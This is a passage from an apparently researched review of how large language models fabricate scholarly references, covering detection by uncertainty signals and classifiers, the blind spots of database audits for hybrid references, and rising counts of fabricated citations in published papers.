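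Another of the study's measurements avoids the base-rate problem. Chakrabarti compared the probabilities that four Qwen3 models gave to each token with those of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The smaller models tended to give tokens in unsupported claims higher probabilities than the larger model did. The area under the ROC curve for this signal was 0.68 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.71 for the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The signal is weak and requires a larger model, but when all four models were compared with the same 14-billion-parameter model, errors did not become harder to detect as size increased.

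Chakrabarti does not report results for references separately, so the study provides little direct evidence about fabricated ones. In Chen and colleagues' data, the models did best on the first two references, and the error rate leveled off after that. This fits poorly with errors compounding down a list, which should have kept raising the rate.

Errors seem more likely to compound inside a single reference, because every later field depends on the names already written. Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty about the next token jumps when an unsupported claim begins and drops halfway back within about one token, while its disagreement with the larger model takes three to five tokens to fall by half. If references behave the same way, a model may be unsure only when it chooses the first wrong surname, and then complete the reference with apparent confidence. A detector that averages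 uncertainty over the whole reference could miss that brief signal, so checking the first tokens of each field separately may work better.

### Rarity and plausibility

Detection becomes less useful as fabrications become rarer, whether or not larger models' errors are any more plausible. In Agrawal and colleagues' small GPT-4 sample, the consistency test caught 27 of 30 invented titles and wrongly flagged nine of 30 real ones. If these rates hold in general, about 73% of flagged titles would be invented at GPT-4's fabrication rate of 46.8%. If a better model fabricated only 5% of its titles and the test worked equally well, about 14% of flagged titles would be invented. A reader would have to check about seven flagged titles to find one invention, and many of the others would probably be obscure works that the reader could use.

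The evidence that larger models' errors are harder to detect because they are more plausible is much weaker. GPT-4's repeated answers show that an invented reference can pass a consistency test by resembling a well-known work, but only a few such examples exist, and nobody in these studies measured whether they become more common with model size. Detection did not decline with size in the two comparisons across model sizes that do not depend on the base rate. However, each model judged its own titles in one comparison, and the other relied on a weak signal in general text, so neither rules out an effect of plausibility. A direct test would take equal numbers of real and invented references from models of several sizes, record how closely each invention resembles a real work, and run the same detector on all of them.

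## Do the remaining fabrications deceive readers and database checks?

Plausibility should not matter if anyone can look a reference up. An invented paper with famous authors and a perfect format is as absent from a library catalog as a clumsy one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, call this one of the easiest kinds of hallucination to detect, since references are separate items and indexes of real works already exist. (They are a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who compared prompts.)

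The argument holds only if people do the lookup and the lookup gives the right answer. Often neither is true.

### Real works that a search does not find

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in an index built from two large scholarly databases and found 95.1%. Most of the other 4.9% were unmatched for reasons unrelated to language models. Some were web pages or news articles, and others had titles that the software had misread. After they removed non-academic sources and extracted the titles again, 1.54% remained unmatched. They then searched for those in Google Scholar.

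An estimated 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were fabricated in August 2025. If a simple search fails to find 4.9% of references, only about one in 13 of those missing references is fabricated. Someone who has seen the search miss many real works may reasonably stop treating a failed search as a warning.

Checking by hand does not resolve every case. Naddaf and Quill report that, of the 100 most suspicious publications in the *Nature* analysis, 22 had genuine references and 13 could not be settled either way. Some of those 13 cited regional journals in languages other than English. Works that are little cited, recent or published in small journals are probably the most likely to be missing from an index, and large models also get these works wrong most often.

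### Records of works that do not exist

Google Scholar has entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can get its own entry. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay, a librarian, discusses a nonexistent paper with 43 citations there, whose supposed authors had written on related subjects. Tay points out that such references predate language models, but Zhao and colleagues found that they have become much more common since 2024 in all of the four collections they studied.

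Zhao and colleagues' method has the same weakness. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a clearly matching record, or if several papers had consistently cited a work with that title. The paper with 43 citations could therefore pass. The second condition presumably helps the method accept real works that no index covers, such as old reports, so dropping it would create more false alarms.

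A model that repeatedly invents the same reference is the most likely to produce a false record, because several users may cite that reference independently. GPT-4 credited a nonexistent operations research book to Hillier and Lieberman every time, and this invention could spread in that way.

### What a loose match accepts

Real references contain typing errors, abbreviations and missing subtitles, so a search has to tolerate some differences. Naser scores each match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, up to 20 for the authors and up to 20 for the year. The title's points are proportional to its similarity to the title in the database, which is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. A reference needs 80 points to pass the main rule and 65 to pass the looser one.

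The table applies this to the made-up paper by Okafor and Brandt (2017), "Traffic noise and fledging in kestrels". It assumes that the authors and the year each get either full points or no points.

| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right title and year, but credited to Hollis and Dvorak | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Real |
| Right title, but credited to Hollis and Dvorak with the wrong year | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Fabricated |
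| "Traffic noise and nesting in kestrels", right authors and year | 43 | 20 | 20 | 83 | Real |
| "Traffic noise and nesting in owls", right authors and year | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 | Fabricated |
| Entirely correct, but the database adds the subtitle "a field study in four cities" | 33 | 20 | 20 | 73 | Fabricated |

The rule accepts a hybrid with entirely wrong authors and rejects a correct reference that leaves out a subtitle. The looser rule accepts the correct reference, but also the invented paper on owls. Missing subtitles may be one reason most of the near-matches that Naser had checked were real.

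The number of hybrids that passed is uncertain. Naser had a model with web search look for the exact titles and authors of 75 accepted references, and it classified all 75 as real. The true share of false references could still be as high as about 4%, or some 1,600 of the 40,529 accepted. Accepted references with entirely wrong author lists are therefore probably uncommon. The check is weaker evidence about partly invented lists, since the model may have accepted references with a few wrong coauthors.

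A large audit of published papers, led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026 and has a similar blind spot. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team took references that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and compared each with the record for that identifier. If the two disagreed, they searched for the title in four databases. They counted the reference as fabricated only if no database had the title, and recorded an error if the title existed but the identifier belonged to another work. A hybrid with a real title therefore never counts as fabricated, whatever authors it lists.

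Zhao and colleagues also judge references by title alone. They say existing estimates suggest that real titles with wrong details are a minor problem compared with the numbers they report. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) applies a stricter standard to papers at leading conferences, requiring each reference to lead to a real work with compatible authors. That standard would catch the hybrid in the first row of the table.

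### Do larger models write more hybrids?

A larger model memorizes more titles and names, so a larger share of its faulty references might be hybrids of real parts. If so, title-only checks would miss more of its faulty references. None of the audits discussed here reports the share of hybrids by model size, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Chen and colleagues' figures for the two sizes of Qwen2.5 suggest an increase. Among references with at least one wrong field, the share with a correct title rose from 27% at 14 billion parameters to 35% at 32 billion. But this compares only two models, and the figures include real papers with only a wrong year or DOI. In the test of 26 models on biomedical passages, Claude Opus 4.6 got author lists right far more often than the older Sonnet 4.5, so wrong authors can also become rarer as models improve.

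Naser sorted the references that failed the main rule by score. Overall, 58.3% were close matches (65–79 points), 31% were "near misses" (50–64), 4.7% were "distant chimeras" (30–49) and 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. Close matches made up about 64% of the failures for Llama 4 Scout and 65% for the larger Maverick, so the larger model's failures show no sign of resembling real papers more closely. For GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest fabrication rate, 37% of the failures were distant chimeras, compared with 1–3% for nearly every model outside the GPT-5 family.

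The score measures similarity to a database record, not how convincing a reference looks, so this does not necessarily mean that the best model's fabrications are less plausible. If a model invented a title for two real researchers and dated it to a year in which they published on the subject, the authors and year could earn 40 points and a few shared words another five. The reference would count as a distant chimera, but a specialist might still find it entirely believable. The GPT-5-mini result is also based on only about 150 references, and that model seems to have copied most of its references from a list.

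More seriously, this classification misses some hybrids, because a hybrid with a real title and year scores 80 and is never counted as a failure. If larger models wrote more of these hybrids, Naser's audit would record a lower fabrication rate for those models instead of a higher share of hybrids.

### What the text alone reveals

A classifier can recognize some fabrications without a database. Naser trained one on 27 features of a reference's text, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and whether the DOI had a valid format. Its AUC was 0.876 when the training and test references came from the same ten models. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the average AUC was 0.834.

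Author-related features, taken together, were the best clue. Fabricated references named slightly fewer authors than real ones (1.81 on average, compared with 2.07), and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. They were also dated about a year later. No single feature was very informative. The year was the best, with an AUC of only 0.619.

If better models wrote more convincing references, the classifier should do worse on the models that fabricate least. These are its results on each model when it had trained only on the other nine:

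| Model | Fabrication rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 0.888 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 0.866 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 0.836 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 0.916 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 0.672 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 0.883 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 0.893 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 0.882 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 0.739 |

The two columns are almost unrelated (correlation −0.16). The larger model's references were harder to classify in the Llama 4 family but easier in the GPT-5 family. In both comparisons by generation, the newer model's references were harder to classify. GPT-5-mini scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini, and Haiku 4.5 scored well below Haiku 3.5. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Haiku 4.5 also fabricated more than Haiku 3.5, so its lower score cannot come from having fewer, better fabrications.

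The classifier may also have learned to detect something other than fabrication. Its training labels came from the main rule, which produced many false alarms, and its training data apparently included references that models picked from lists. A copied reference would keep the list's format for authors' names, so a feature such as "et al." may partly distinguish copied references from recalled ones.

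The same problem affects another check that Naser recommends, trusting references that several models give independently. Only 16.5% of titles given by a single model matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of titles given by three or more. But models that choose from the same list will often pick the same real papers, so the 95.6% figure could be considerably lower for references written from memory.

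### Checking every field

The best defense against hybrids is to compare every part of a reference with an independent record. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a system that does this and a test set to measure it. They altered real references to make 2,500 false ones:

- 1,000 have a false title, with a technical term replaced, the wording paraphrased, or a new title invented on the same topic.
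- 1,000 have false authors, with names added, removed, altered or entirely invented.
- 500 have a false venue, year or identifier.

The test set also contains 3,586 unaltered references. A second set contains 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts and scholarly records. Shi and colleagues call all the faulty references fake, although many would count as metadata errors under the definitions used here.

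Their system searches the web and scholarly databases, and a language model compares the results with the reference. Titles must match word for word, apart from punctuation and similar details. Author names can vary in spelling and author lists can be shortened, but the system rejects a reference that names other people in place of a substantial part of the author list. It also ignores evidence that comes only from another paper's reference list, which should exclude false records like the one with 43 citations.

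| Checker | Faulty references caught, altered set | Correct references flagged, altered set | Faulty references caught, real-world set | Correct references flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in the first set but almost half of those in the second. The first set came from clean database entries, while authors had written the references in the second, with the usual variations. Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references behave like real errors because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of the faulty references in both sets. They don't compare the results for correct references, which GPTZero flagged nearly three times as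 often in the second set as in the first.

CiteAudit did much better than the alternatives, though its developers also designed the test and decided what counted as an error. The totals combine all three kinds of alteration, so readers can't tell from them how often it misses a hybrid with the wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are fabricated. At that rate, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that only about one in 20 of the references CiteAudit flags is faulty.

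*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes a test with a third verdict, besides "real" and "fake", for doubtful cases such as nicknames, transliterated names and sources outside scholarly indexes. This seems sensible, since a checker with only two verdicts would have to guess about such references.

### What got past authors and reviewers

The *Lancet* audit covered papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to February 2026. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.47 million papers. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. In one 2025 paper on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked did not exist. All 18 fit the paper's narrow subject, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024.

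Zhao and colleagues used a different method and got much larger numbers. They measured how many titles could not be matched before language models came into wide use, and treated any later increase as fabrication. They estimated that by August 2025, fabricated references made up 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. For the whole of 2025, they projected a total of 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections.

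The two audits disagree about how common fabricated references are in PubMed Central. At about 51 references per paper, one audit's rate of 0.27% means nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is 27 times the *Lancet* audit's figure of 51.3 for the end of 2025. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 23% of references. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so a large share of the fabrications may be in that 23%. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) also notes that the team estimated 91% of its flagged references to be fabricated, but did not estimate how many fabrications it missed.

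The higher estimate may be too high, because anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as indexes falling behind the newest papers, would look like fabrication. Zhao and colleagues still consider their figure conservative and report that it held up under several alternative analyses. The true number is probably between the two estimates, but neither audit shows where.

Fabricated references also got into papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, which sells its checker to publishers and conferences, reported 100 of them. One has the title of a real paper on web-browsing software, but its authors are "John Doe and Jane Smith" and its identifier leads to a different article. It would pass a check of the title alone. Anyone who read the authors' names should have been suspicious, but the reference was still published.

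Conferences and arXiv have begun to penalize fabricated references. NeurIPS treats them as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, rejected at least 647 submissions to its 2026 meeting for fabricated references, judging by the test set in *Source or It Didn't Happen*. In May 2026 arXiv clarified that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). CERN Courier (2026) gives nonexistent references and comments the model left in the text as examples of such evidence.

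The penalty will probably work best against the crudest cases. An author can hardly explain away a reference that lists John Doe as an author, but might blame a reference manager for a real title with the wrong coauthors. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged for false references remain uncorrected.

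### Why the rising counts are not evidence of greater plausibility

It is tempting to read these numbers as a sign that newer models write more convincing fabrications. But the number that reach print is a product of three quantities:

published fabrications = references taken from models × fabrication rate × share that survive checking

Plausibility and the effort people put into checking affect only the last of these. The following figures are invented, but each of the last two rows reproduces the rise in the *Lancet* audit from about four to 57 per 10,000 papers.

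| Per 10,000 papers | References taken from models | Fabrication rate | Share that survive | Published fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 40% | 1% | 4 |
| Early 2026, if only use grew | 28,500 | 20% | 1% | 57 |
| Early 2026, if survival also grew | 5,700 | 20% | 5% | 57 |

In the second row, models fabricate half as often and their fabrications are no harder to notice. In the third row, more of the fabrications survive, but this could be because authors became less careful. We can't tell from published papers which row is closer to the truth.

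They also rarely show which model wrote a reference or whether the model worked from memory. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that search tools and automated research assistants may explain the delay. Some fabrications may not involve a language model. The *Lancet* team lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, among the possible causes.

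Published fabrications are also the ones that authors and editors did not remove. If they remove the most obvious ones, the rest will look plausible even if most of what the models wrote was crude. The evidence on how much they remove seems to conflict. Naddaf and Quill quote the head of a screening company, who says it flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in publications. But Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions.

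Both can be true if journals reject many papers that contain fabrications but rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept. The bioRxiv comparison includes only papers that a journal eventually published. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern at arXiv, where rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the fabrication rate of accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation, because moderators do not systematically check reference lists.

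### What readers notice

A fabricated reference may reach print because nobody checked it, so its publication doesn't show that it deceived a careful reader. Earlier reviews found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, which suggests that peer reviewers seldom checked references even before chatbots existed.

Naddaf and Quill describe a case in which the supposed author of a faulty reference, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, noticed it himself. He learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A coauthor of the dental paper said that the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had reviewed all of them independently. Google Scholar had apparently matched the faulty reference to Cabanac's real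 work, so a quick search might have led the team to think the reference was correct.

Familiar names may make fabrications easier to believe. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. The exposure view predicts this because models encounter prominent names more often in training. But people writing papers may also be more likely to keep a reference when they recognize a name, and the published record is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

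How well readers know the literature probably matters too. On arXiv, papers with fabricated references had senior authors who had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. They may have known too little of the literature to notice that a cited work didn't exist, or they may have relied more on chatbots.

None of these studies asked people to judge references from models of different sizes. An experiment could give specialists equal numbers of real and invented references from a small and a large model of the same family, on the same topics. The specialists would judge them first without searching, then with a few minutes to search. If they accepted most of the small model's inventions without searching, the large model's more plausible inventions could deceive them only slightly more often until they began to search.
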